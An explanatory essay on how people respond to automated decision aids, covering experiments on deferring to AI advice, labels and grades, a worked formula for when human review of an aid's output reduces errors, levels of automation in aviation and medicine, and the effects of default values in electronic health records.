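Many decisions cannot be averaged because they have no halfway answer. An air traffic controller, for example, has to judge whether two aircraft will come too close. Evidence accumulation models treat such a choice as a race between the possible answers. Evidence for each answer adds up as the person studies the screen, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. People with higher thresholds wait for more evidence, so they are slower and usually more accurate.

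*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a machine's advice can affect the race between answers. Excitation adds to the rate at which evidence builds for the recommended answer, and inhibition subtracts from the rate for the other answer. The table works through an invented case in which two aircraft are in conflict, the aid wrongly advises "no conflict", and each answer needs 10 units of evidence. It leaves out the random variation in the full model and the time a person needs to take in the display and press a key.

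| | "Conflict" | "No conflict" | What the person answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 units a second, done in 2.5 s | 2 units a second, done in 5 s | "Conflict" after 2.5 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition of 1 | 3 units a second, done in 3.3 s | 2 units a second, done in 5 s | "Conflict" after 3.3 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation of 3 | 4 units a second, done in 2.5 s | 5 units a second, done in 2 s | "No conflict" after 2 s |

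In this example, inhibition slows the person but they still answer correctly, whereas excitation leads them to a fast, wrong answer. Stronger inhibition could still let the wrong answer win. Excitation could produce an answer without evidence from the screen, since 3 units a second from the advice alone would reach the threshold in 3.3 seconds. Inhibition could not, because it only takes evidence away. This difference is how the model distinguishes an aid that people use for advice from one that triggers the response.

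Researchers can't observe these rates directly, so they estimate them from how often people are right and how long they take, with and without advice, on closely matched pairs of aircraft. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, by Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, describes a 2021 experiment in which 24 students and members of the public each made 2,400 such decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Those figures put overall accuracy with the aid at about 92%, slightly better than either the participants or the aid alone.

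When participants resisted wrong advice and answered correctly, they took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 on matched trials without advice. Correct advice did not speed them up. Inhibition would produce this pattern, and in the fitted model inhibition was large, excitation was small, and the thresholds hardly moved. The advice slowed the accumulation of evidence against it, but participants still required about as much evidence before answering.

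Participants had reason to be wary of accepting the advice, because accepting wrong advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting correct advice. They did not know the exact ratio, but they knew which mistake was worse.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, then varied the aid's accuracy. When the aid was right 75% of the time, participants mainly used it as an adviser. When it was right 95% of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, which gave the aid a more autonomous influence on their answers. The more reliable aid also had larger effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it more. Participants who trusted an aid more tended to accumulate more evidence directly from its advice. Drawing on these experiments, the 2026 tutorial suggests as a rough rule that people rely largely on inhibition while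 the aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation once it is better.

A person who is right 89% of the time has good reason to leave some decisions to an aid that is right 95% of the time. But human review is the weakest safeguard with the best aids, because their mistakes are so rare that people get little practice in catching them.

These decisions took about two seconds, with an eight-second limit, and participants had to press a key whatever the aid advised. A default would change the decision process in a way the experiments did not test. If the preselected answer goes through without a response, even a well-founded doubt has no effect on the outcome if it builds too slowly to reach its threshold before the person moves on to the next case.

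### When the label shapes the evidence

The air traffic participants learned of each mistake immediately. Physicians also learn from results, but the results they see depend on whom they treat, which a decision aid can influence.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

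In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
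| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians used the labels to decide whom to treat, and their ratings at the end still agreed with the labels. A physician with average habits treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. Roughly 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then have recovered. Because the drug worked, the group that got it more often also recovered more often, and this seemed to confirm the wrong labels. To detect the error, the physician had to compare recovery among treated patients only. A typical physician also had just three untreated patients in the favoured group, which is very little evidence for judging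 what the drug added.

With the useless drug, about 21 of 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physician did. The totals were therefore no evidence for the label, but the ratings still differed by about 20 points. Vinas and colleagues suggest this reflects a causal illusion, in which people credit a treatment because they have often seen patients recover after it. Physicians who prescribed the useless drug more often also rated it more highly, for both kinds of patient. This is consistent with the illusion, but physicians who already believed in the drug may instead have prescribed it more. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment in which every physician sees the same outcomes, whatever they would have prescribed.

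The physicians' average estimate of the working drug's effectiveness in patients labelled less sensitive (51 in the table) was almost exactly right, yet they had withheld the drug from 44% of those patients. At the drug's true effectiveness, this meant six or seven fewer recoveries among each physician's patients.

The task was artificial because the physicians had no patient history, no second source to consult, and no information about whether the AI was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it was validated, as a physician in a hospital would often be right to do. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human colleague. In the team's earlier study, which used similarly wrong labels, members of the public had behaved in much the same way. So the physicians may have been following a classification, and its AI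 source may have mattered little.

### The same mark from a colleague and from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports that comparison for another profession. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader. They also randomly assigned each teacher an exercise with either four of its five elements right, for a fair mark of 8, or only one, for a fair mark of 2. A checklist showed which elements were correct, so the right mark took a few seconds to work out.

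The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's final mark and the fair one. If a teacher kept the preselected 5, the gap was three points.

| | Marked by a colleague | Marked by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (fair mark 8): average gap | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mark too lenient (fair mark 2): average gap | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points after adjustment for differences between the teachers, or 22% of the gap when the mark carried a colleague's name. Without the adjustment, it widened the gap by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out, on its own, an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

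In the experiment, teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed that an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues go further, describing the teachers as sceptical of lenient AI marks and as returning to the fair grade, but the averages do not support this. Teachers left a wider gap after lenient marks than after harsh ones under either label, and a gap of 1.8 out of a possible three is far from a full correction.

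If every teacher's own estimate had been the fair mark, the averaging formula would give the weight they placed on the 5 as the gap divided by three. For harsh marks, that weight is about 0.46 when the mark was attributed to a colleague and 0.53 when it was attributed to the AI. The calculation is crude, because some teachers surely had their own views on partial credit and no group graded the exercise without a mark on it. Still, it suggests that most of the influence came from having a number on the page, and that the word "AI" added a little.

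The label's effect is also hard to explain. Goulas and colleagues propose that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in a machine, and in their statistical analysis, they attribute most of the effect to how able the grader seemed. But in their descriptive results, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, which would count against this explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given. The evidence for the effect itself is much stronger than the evidence for the explanation because it comes from random assignment.

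### When people defer and when they step in

People's general beliefs about AI are a poor predictor of whether they will correct it. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let an AI grade, but they let its harsh marks stand more often. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitude to AI nor how reliable they found this one predicted how often they gave the drug. Trust was associated with direct accumulation in the 2023 air traffic experiment, where participants rated an aid they had just used hundreds of times, but there was no significant link in the 2021 experiment. Goulas and colleagues also found the clearest label effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between such groups are uncertain, but the results do not support the idea that people at ease with technology are better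 at checking AI.

The aid's quality relative to the person's own judgment is a stronger explanation for why a preselected option stands. People deferred more to the 95% aid than to the 75% one, as they should have. But this adjustment depends on usable feedback, and the physicians' own prescribing had skewed the outcomes they saw.

Making an error easy to see does not ensure that people fully correct it, as the teachers with the checklist showed. Penalizing wrong acceptance may help, as in the 2021 air traffic experiment, but that experiment had no group without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the participants' resistance was due to it.

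In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback from which they could judge their own skill. Across three experiments, comparing the algorithm's accuracy with their own encouraged people to rely on the aid selectively. Clinicians can seldom make this comparison. A form that arrives with 500 mg already entered keeps no record of what the clinician would have prescribed without it, so there is nothing to compare with the software's dose when the outcome is known.

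## Deciding whether the aid should inform, suggest, select or act

A designer has to choose the level of automation separately for each type of decision. Hospital ordering software, for example, might calculate doses, check for interactions and renew repeat prescriptions, and it need not use the same level for all three. The choice depends mainly on how serious the possible errors are, how much time there is to decide, how often the aid is right in routine and in unusual cases, and how hard its output is to check.

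If the software gets the antibiotic dose wrong, too much may poison the patient and too little may let the infection spread. These errors rarely do equal harm, and the harm also depends on whether a pharmacist or a later blood test would reveal the mistake in time. The clinician usually has a few minutes to decide, but less if the patient is deteriorating. Dosing formulas generally assume that the kidneys are working at a steady rate, so the software will probably do well with stable patients and worse with those whose kidneys are failing or recovering quickly.

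A clinician can easily check the dose if the form shows this morning's kidney result beside the dosing table. Checking is much harder if a model has combined twenty measurements, because the clinician would have to redo the calculation to find a mistake.

### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose the software preselects a dose and a clinician reviews it. The aid's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its selections that are correct. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of its wrong selections that the clinician corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct selections that the clinician wrongly changes.

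Without review, the error rate is 1 − a. With review, some wrong selections slip through, and the clinician spoils some correct ones:

error rate with review = (1 − a)(1 − c) + af

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce:

(1 − a)c > af

This assumes that a clinician who catches a wrong dose replaces it with a right one.

If an aid is right 95% of the time, it gets 50 of 1,000 doses wrong. A clinician who reviews those orders and wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct doses adds 19 errors. If the clinician also corrects half of the aid's errors, or 25, the error rate falls from 5% to 4.4%. If they correct only a fifth, or 10, it rises to 5.9%. Review reduces errors only if the clinician catches more than 38% of the wrong doses.

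Another way to write the condition is c/f > a/(1 − a). With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong dose as a right one. Telling clinicians to be more suspicious may not achieve this, because a suspicious reviewer changes more right doses as well as more wrong ones.

The next table keeps the false override rate at 2% and varies the aid's accuracy.

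| Aid's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 without review | Catch rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 8% |
| 90% | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 50 | 38% |
| 98% | 20 | 98% |
| 99% | 10 | None is high enough |

With an aid that is 99% accurate, even a clinician who caught every wrong dose would do more harm than good by this count, correcting 10 errors but introducing about 20.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, however. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, perhaps because the missed errors are overdoses while the false overrides are slightly low doses that someone can raise the next day. Without review, the 50 wrong doses do as much harm as 500 false overrides. The clinician who catches a fifth of them leaves 40, which do as much harm as 400 false overrides, and adds 19 actual false overrides, for a total of 419. Review therefore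 raises the number of errors from 50 to 59 but reduces the total harm by 16%. With this weighting, the break-even catch rate falls from 38% to 3.8%.

Review also takes time. Here 1,000 reviews save the equivalent of 81 false overrides, so review isn't worthwhile if the time spent on each one is a greater loss than about a twelfth of a false override.

An overall accuracy figure can also obscure which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients have stable kidneys, and the aid is right for 98% of them but only 68% of the other 100, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If the clinician corrects half of the wrong doses in both groups and introduces errors into 2% of the right ones, reviewing everyone leaves 44 errors. Reviewing only the 100 unusual patients leaves about 35, because among the stable patients the clinician would introduce about 18 errors and correct 9. If a missed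 error were ten times as harmful as an introduced one, reviewing the stable patients would also be worthwhile.

A hospital can make this comparison only if it can recognise the unusual patients in advance, and its reviewers may catch fewer errors in those cases. It would have to estimate *c* and *f* by testing the reviewers on cases with known answers. Approval records alone, such as logs of how often programmers accept an AI agent's requests, don't show which accepted requests were wrong.

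### Agreeing with an aid and choosing with its help

The formula compares an aid with review to the same aid without review. A designer also needs to know how well people would do if the aid only advised them, or if they had no aid. Mahoney and Houpt (2019) made both comparisons in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*.

Students played the part of quality inspectors, accepting short bars and rejecting long ones. In some trials they judged the bar themselves, with or without a recommendation on the screen. In others they had to agree or disagree with the recommendation. Judging with a recommendation is level 4 on the ten-level scale, and agreeing or disagreeing with one is level 5. The aid was right either 95% or 80% of the time, and the bars were either easy or hard to tell apart. The table gives the results for the 44 students in the analysis.

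| | Correct, easy bars | Correct, hard bars | Median time, easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 84.8% | 75.8% | 0.64 s, 0.65 s |
| 95% aid, student chooses | 91.4% | 86.5% | 0.67 s, 0.69 s |
| 95% aid, student agrees or disagrees | 93.0% | 89.3% | 0.66 s, 0.66 s |
| 80% aid, student chooses | 85.3% | 78.7% | 0.66 s, 0.69 s |
| 80% aid, student agrees or disagrees | 82.7% | 77.5% | 0.81 s, 0.83 s |

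Whether students did better by responding to an aid's recommendation or by making the choice themselves depended on the aid. With the 95% aid, they did slightly better when they only had to agree or disagree. With the 80% aid, they did slightly worse that way and took about 0.15 seconds longer. Mahoney and Houpt suggest that people asked to agree or disagree first work out their own answer and then compare it with the aid's, unless they trust the aid enough to skip both steps. Some students appeared to skip them, agreeing very quickly whatever the aid recommended. The researchers fitted an evidence accumulation model and found that the response threshold was lowest when students were agreeing or disagreeing with the 95% aid, which implies that they were least cautious then.

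The students still did worse than the 95% aid would have done alone. Their review raised the error rate from 5% to 7% for easy bars and to 10.7% for hard ones. To reach 10.7%, they must have rejected at least 6% of the aid's correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its mistakes. The size of the gap between the students and the aid is somewhat uncertain, because Mahoney and Houpt also give the aid's accuracy as 92% in their discussion. If that figure is right, review slightly reduced errors on the easy bars but still increased them on the hard ones.

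The students' only information was the same bar that the aid had judged. A clinician who knows that the patient has just started dialysis has information that the software may lack, and could catch errors that the dose alone would not reveal.

### Displaying a condition or recommending an action

An aid can do more than inform users by asking for their agreement. Researchers have also studied the step before this, in which the aid recommends what to do after describing the situation.

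A single system can inform about one thing and act on another. Ice on an aircraft impairs its performance and control, but these effects are hard to sense. When an airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, its flight recorder had stored 96 measurements, but the crew did not have the analysis that later helped to explain the accident. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that would estimate the effects of ice during flight. It would tell pilots about the ice, switch on the ice protection automatically, and in severe cases limit how the aircraft could manoeuvre.

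*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested two in-flight icing displays with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. The location of the ice matters because recovering from a tailplane stall can require nearly the opposite of what a wing stall requires.

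Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots without an aid, and the gap was larger with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes the worse performance mainly to pilots following the aid even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

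Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No real aid is, so taken literally, this advice would rule out command displays in all such work. But how often the aid is wrong should matter, as well as how serious its mistakes are. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots using a command display choose correctly 95% of the time when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong, and that with a status display the figures are 92% and 60%. The command display raises accuracy by three percentage points when the aid is right and lowers it by 20 when the aid is wrong, so it produces fewer errors overall if the aid is right more than 87% of the time. If the errors that follow a wrong command are also more dangerous, the threshold is higher.

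Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 in a simulated command-and-control task. They compared an aid that organised information with three that supported the decision to different degrees. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid helped when its advice was accurate, but wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than working unaided. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one option as the best.

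### Where the cost appeared in a repair task

Manzey and colleagues' own experiment complicates this pattern. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and repair its faults, then split them into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid, the second received only a diagnosis of each fault, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of repairs to make. In the fourth group, the aid carried out the entire repair once the student approved its diagnosis and plan.

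Students with any of the three aids diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one. Students whose aid did the repairs took 21 seconds on average to identify a fault, compared with 28 for the other aided groups. The oxygen was also outside its safe range for less time in this group, and these students reported the largest drop in workload.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that this could happen and told them to check. Six of the 14 students who received only diagnoses followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven who also had a repair list and five whose aid would do the repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The diagnosis alone was apparently enough to mislead people, and adding a repair list or automatic repair had no detectable effect. But with one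 wrong diagnosis per student and 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Review was still worthwhile here. Of the 42 students with an aid, 24 (57%) did not follow the wrong diagnosis, and they changed almost none of the correct ones.

People can miss an aid's mistake even when they have looked at the evidence. Eleven of the other 18 students missed the wrong diagnosis although they had opened every reading they needed to detect it. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, and Manzey and colleagues compare such errors to looking without seeing. While the aid was working properly, students made a smaller share of the necessary checks for the most complex faults (91.1%) than for the simplest (97.6%). The drop was mostly among students whose aid did the repairs, and they tended to skip the checks that required them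 to operate the system.

At the end, every student had to work without an aid. Those who had received diagnoses or repair lists controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs controlled it slightly worse. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that letting an aid act also makes people lose practice in the work they must take over when it fails.

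By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues on a version of the same simulator, people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who carried out its recommendations themselves. They also coped better when the aid later failed completely. But they had a fixed time in which to veto, so the two groups also worked under different time pressure.

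### The dispute over a general trade-off

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of fewer than 20 experiments on automation. They ranked the designs in each by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out the action. As the degree rose, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned properly, but when it failed, they performed worse and understood less of what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These problems were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

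The meta-analysis shows the direction of the effects, but a designer still has to weigh the gain in routine cases against the loss when the aid fails, as in the icing example. Two aids could have the same gains and losses at each level of automation but warrant different levels because one fails once in 20 cases and the other once in 20,000.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) thought the evidence for the effect was weak where the work is complex. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested its predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that features of the simulation and its measures limited what the result could show.

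Both sides have a point. A failure to find an effect is weak evidence against it unless the experiment could have detected it. But much of the evidence for the effect comes from people with a few hours' training, who have no colleagues to consult and no established procedures for failures. Plant operators have both, which might well protect them from the effect. Still, Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, studied experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results, so expertise does not make the laboratory work irrelevant.

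In an earlier response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning said they try to support designers with knowledge from prototypes and realistic simulations, and not mainly with "models of questionable predictive value". Designers who can run a realistic simulation should probably rely on it first. If they can't, they can still treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to test failures as well as routine cases.

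Degree of automation also covers both choosing an action and carrying it out, which a designer can automate separately. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students eliminate moving targets on a screen under ten divisions of labour between person and computer. The students eliminated the most targets when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies, and having it share in choosing between strategies made no significant difference. The task was a simple game, but automating the execution of a person's decisions is common. For example, a clinician who chooses a dose and leaves the software to send it to the pharmacy, schedule it and label it has automated much of the work without letting the aid select anything.

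### A level for the antibiotic dose

Suppose the hospital tests its software and finds the accuracies used earlier, 98% for patients with stable kidneys and 68% for the rest. Suppose also that its clinicians, using the kidney result and the dosing table, choose the right dose for 93% of patients with stable kidneys and 85% of the others.

The software chooses doses for stable patients better than the clinicians do, so there is a good case for letting it select the dose. Whether a clinician should then review the dose depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false override. If they are equally harmful, clinicians would have to catch 98% of the software's errors for review to prevent as much harm as it causes. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, they would have to catch only 9.8%. Review seems sensible here, since the clinician has to sign the order anyway and has time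 to check it.

For the other patients, a selected dose would be wrong almost a third of the time. Even if clinicians corrected half of those errors and wrongly changed only 2% of the correct doses, 17% of the final doses would be wrong, compared with 15% if they worked from the information alone. For these patients, the software should show the recent kidney results and how they are changing, and leave the dose to the clinician. The same form can work differently for each group, provided that the software can recognise which patients are stable.

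### When the aid should act by itself

Sometimes a person cannot respond in time, or at all. A fighter pilot in a hard turn may lose consciousness as acceleration drains blood from the brain, and may be unable to fly for 20 seconds or more, which is long enough for a jet in a steep dive to hit the ground. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, and it may not help a conscious one who is disoriented or absorbed in a target.

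The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and calculates the manoeuvre that would avoid the ground. It waits until almost the last moment at which that manoeuvre would still work, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

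Intervening late is central to the design because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened early would get in their way and give them a reason to switch it off. By the time this system acts, a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already. The developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The pilot can also override the system.

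In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep, high-speed dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten F-16 pilots, and the F-35 also had it.

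Such a count depends on the judgment that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving at the ground. A full assessment would also include the crashes the system failed to prevent and its unnecessary pull-ups. But an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm compared with a death, so the system could make many of them for each pilot saved and still be worth having.

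An approval prompt would defeat the aid's purpose because an unconscious pilot cannot answer it. Without an answer, the aid cannot take the correct action, which has the same effect as a false override. The false override rate in these cases is therefore 100%, and no catch rate could make up for that.

Cars use automatic execution for the same reason. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) gives the example of collision-avoidance braking, which brakes without waiting for the driver. Like the fighter system, it deals with one narrow danger, chooses from very few actions and intervenes when waiting would be worse than almost any mistake.

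Automatic execution may also be justified when people have plenty of time but are less accurate than the aid. The students who judged hard bars made about twice as many errors as the 95% aid would have made alone. If the errors are about equally serious, asking people to approve such an aid's selections takes up their time and makes the results worse. They would do more good by checking a sample of its decisions afterwards, or by taking over the cases it handles poorly. An unhelpful review step can also lead managers to believe, wrongly, that somebody is catching the errors.

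Justifying automatic action on grounds of accuracy requires better evidence than justifying it on grounds of time. If a pilot is unconscious, the system only has to do better than taking no action. If a clinician is available, the hospital has to show that the software is more accurate than the clinician reviewing its output, in both routine and unusual cases, and that its rare errors are not much worse than the clinician's. An aid that is accurate on average can still fail this test badly, as the patients with unstable kidneys show. Automatic execution also removes the delay in which someone might notice a problem, so it suits reversible actions better than irreversible ones.

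### The FAA standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration has a design standard that includes rules on how far automation should go. It applies to the agency's own systems and contractors, mostly in air traffic control and its supporting facilities. In the 2003 edition, the FAA recommends that for tasks with "greater uncertainty and risk", automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. High levels of automation are acceptable when both are relatively low.

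Under this rule, the software could suggest an uncertain and dangerous dose beside an empty field but should not preselect it. The rule fits the evidence on wrong recommendations reasonably well. It is less helpful for a decision with high stakes and little uncertainty, such as whether to pull up before hitting a mountain. The FAA comes closer to covering that case, holding that automation should not be able to veto a user's actions without some means of override, unless the user has too little time to decide.

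The standard also calls for designers to compare manual, partly automated and fully automated versions in realistic simulations, both when the automation works and when it fails. This is close to Jamieson and Skraaning's approach. In the later edition, *Human Factors Design Standard*, Ahlstrom (2016) stresses that applying the rules to a particular system takes expert judgment.

The rule on high-risk tasks may be dropped. In their proposed revision of the 2016 edition, Cardosi and colleagues list it among the existing rules but leave it out of the new chapter on automation. They keep a broader rule that decision aids should give people data for their judgments, not commands they must execute. They also advise against using decision aids when there is too little time to act on a decision, which leaves designers to choose between full automation and none.

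Their draft adds that an aid should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. The supporting research was on alerts, which were better than no alerts once they were right about 70 to 75% of the time, particularly when people were busy. An alert can draw attention to something a person would have missed, but a recommendation about a case they are already examining has to improve on their judgment, and 70% may be far too low for that. Mahoney and Houpt's students judged 84.8% of the easy bars correctly without help, and 82.7% when they had to agree or disagree with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

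## Choosing which option is preselected, and when to leave the field empty

A hospital whose software can fill in the antibiotic dose has to decide which dose, if any, to preselect. The simplest choice is the most common dose. If seven patients in ten need 500 mg, filling in 500 mg for everyone saves more typing than any other fixed dose. The software could instead fill in the dose it predicts for the individual patient, the dose that does the least harm if it is wrong, or the dose that is easiest to reverse. It could also leave the field empty, so that the clinician has to choose.

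The least harmful option is often also the easiest to reverse. A clinician can raise a low dose tomorrow but cannot take back a high one that the patient has swallowed. However, an option that is easy to reverse can still be harmful. If the software holds every order until a new kidney result arrives, the clinician can release the order at any moment, but holding it may still be the most dangerous option on the form for a patient with a fast-spreading infection.

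### When the most common dose is not the safest

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients need 500 mg and the other 300, whose kidneys are weak, need 250 mg. An overdose does ten times as much harm as an underdose. If the form fills in the same dose for everyone, clinicians correct half of the wrong doses and wrongly change 2% of the right ones. If the field is empty, they choose correctly for 90% of the patients in each group.

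The software's own predictions are correct for 95% of each group. Clinicians catch only a fifth of its mistakes because they are rare and look plausible. Clinicians also change 2% of the correct doses, as before. All these figures are invented. In the last column of the table, each overdose counts as ten underdoses.

| What the form fills in | Overdoses | Underdoses | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
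| 500 mg for everyone | 150 | 14 | 164 | 1,514 |
| 250 mg for everyone | 6 | 350 | 356 | 410 |
| The software's prediction | 18 | 41 | 59 | about 220 |
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 100 | 370 |

Preselecting 500 mg leads to fewer than half as many errors as preselecting 250 mg, but to almost four times as much harm. To compare two fixed defaults in general, let *p* be the share of patients who need the common dose. The common dose is the better default if

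p × harm of an underdose > (1 − p) × harm of an overdose

The catch rate and the false override rate don't affect which default is better if they are the same for both defaults and people leave a wrong default alone more often than they change a right one. Here, 500 mg would be the better default only if an overdose were less than 2.3 times as harmful as an underdose (700 divided by 300).

An empty field does less harm than either fixed dose, because clinicians choose the right dose 90% of the time when they have to choose, but correct a wrong preselected dose only half the time. However, preselecting the low dose does less harm than leaving the field empty if an overdose is more than about 12 times as harmful as an underdose, and less harm than preselecting the software's prediction if an overdose is more than about 26 times as harmful.

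The prediction does best in this example because it is right for 95% of patients. Leaving the dose to the clinician was better in the earlier example of patients with unstable kidneys, for whom the software got the dose right only 68% of the time. The table also leaves out the little time clinicians spend filling in an empty field for each patient.

### Default values in hospital records

Hospitals have long experience of defaults that went wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analysed 324 reports of events involving default values in electronic health records. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency began with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, selected the 487 that contained the word "default", and kept the 324 that actually involved a default value.

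In 200 of the reports, the error was a wrong time, such as a dose scheduled too early. Another 71 involved a wrong dose, and 28 involved misuse of a function that stops an order automatically. Only 168 reports included the source of the wrong value. In 128 of these, someone had failed to change a default. In 19, the system had overwritten a value that a user had entered, and in 16, it had filled in information that a user had left out.

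Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients* reports that 97% of the events caused no harm and that four did, two of which required hospitalization. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors* describes two cases that needed treatment or another intervention. One patient received morphine too soon after the previous dose, and the other received a default dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than intended.

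These reports are evidence of how defaults fail, but the numbers can't show how often defaults cause errors, because nobody counted the defaults that were right. The search also missed any event whose reporter didn't realise a default was involved or didn't use the word "default".

Defaults have also improved prescribing. In 2016, Patel and colleagues described a change to the prescription screen at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Doctors could still prescribe a brand-name drug by ticking a box, but otherwise the pharmacy would supply the generic version. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from about 75% to 98%.

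Other hospitals lowered the number of opioid tablets that their software filled in. Chiu and colleagues reported in 2018 that when Yale lowered its default after surgery from 30 tablets to 12, the median prescription fell from 30 to 20 and the average fell by about five. That study compared prescriptions before and after the change, so other efforts to reduce opioid use may have contributed. Montoy and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 by randomly varying the default in two Californian emergency departments, and found that each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription.

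In the averaging formula from earlier, the default in the emergency departments would have a weight of about 0.2, so a hospital that changes a default by ten tablets should expect the average prescription to change by about two. This weight probably averages over clinicians who accepted the default unchanged and others who ignored it, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them did.

Harmful and helpful defaults both take effect because busy people leave them alone, but they differ in how well a single answer can suit everyone. A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the brand, so it suits nearly every patient. The right time for the next dose of morphine depends on when the patient had the last one, which a standard schedule doesn't reflect. According to I Advance Senior Care's summary, wrong times were the most common error, as one would expect if hospitals used standard schedules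 for such decisions.

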